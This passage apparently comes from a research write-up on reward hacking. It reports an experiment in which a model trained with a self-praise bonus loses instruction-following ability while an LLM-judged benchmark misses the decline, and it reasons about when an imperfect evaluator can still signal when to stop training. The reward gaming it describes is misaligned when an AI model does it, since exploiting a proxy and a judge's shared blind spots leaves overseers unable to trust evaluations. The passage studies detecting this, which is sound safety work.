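The rubric experiments show how an evaluation can miss the problem. After Wang and colleagues trained a model with the self-praise bonus, its score on a test of instruction following fell from 31.7 to 23.7. On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark judged by a language model, its score rose from 10.3 to 10.5, while a model trained without the bonus dropped to 8.5. Based on these scores, a rule like EvalStop that used only Arena-Hard would not have stopped training. Wang and colleagues suspect that the judge shares some of the preferences that the model learned to exploit.

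An imperfect evaluation can still show when to stop if its error is small enough. In the earlier example with three answers, the average true reward peaked at 0.82 near t = 11. If the evaluation overrates the bad third answer by 0.3, its average peaks near t = 15, where the average true reward is still 0.81. If it overrates that answer by more than 0.5, it ranks the three answers in the same order as the proxy. Its average then keeps rising while the average true reward falls towards 0.4.

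The size of the evaluator's error thus matters less than whether the evaluator overrates the same outputs as the proxy. More labels from the same evaluator cannot reveal this overlap, so a developer would need a second evaluator with different weaknesses.
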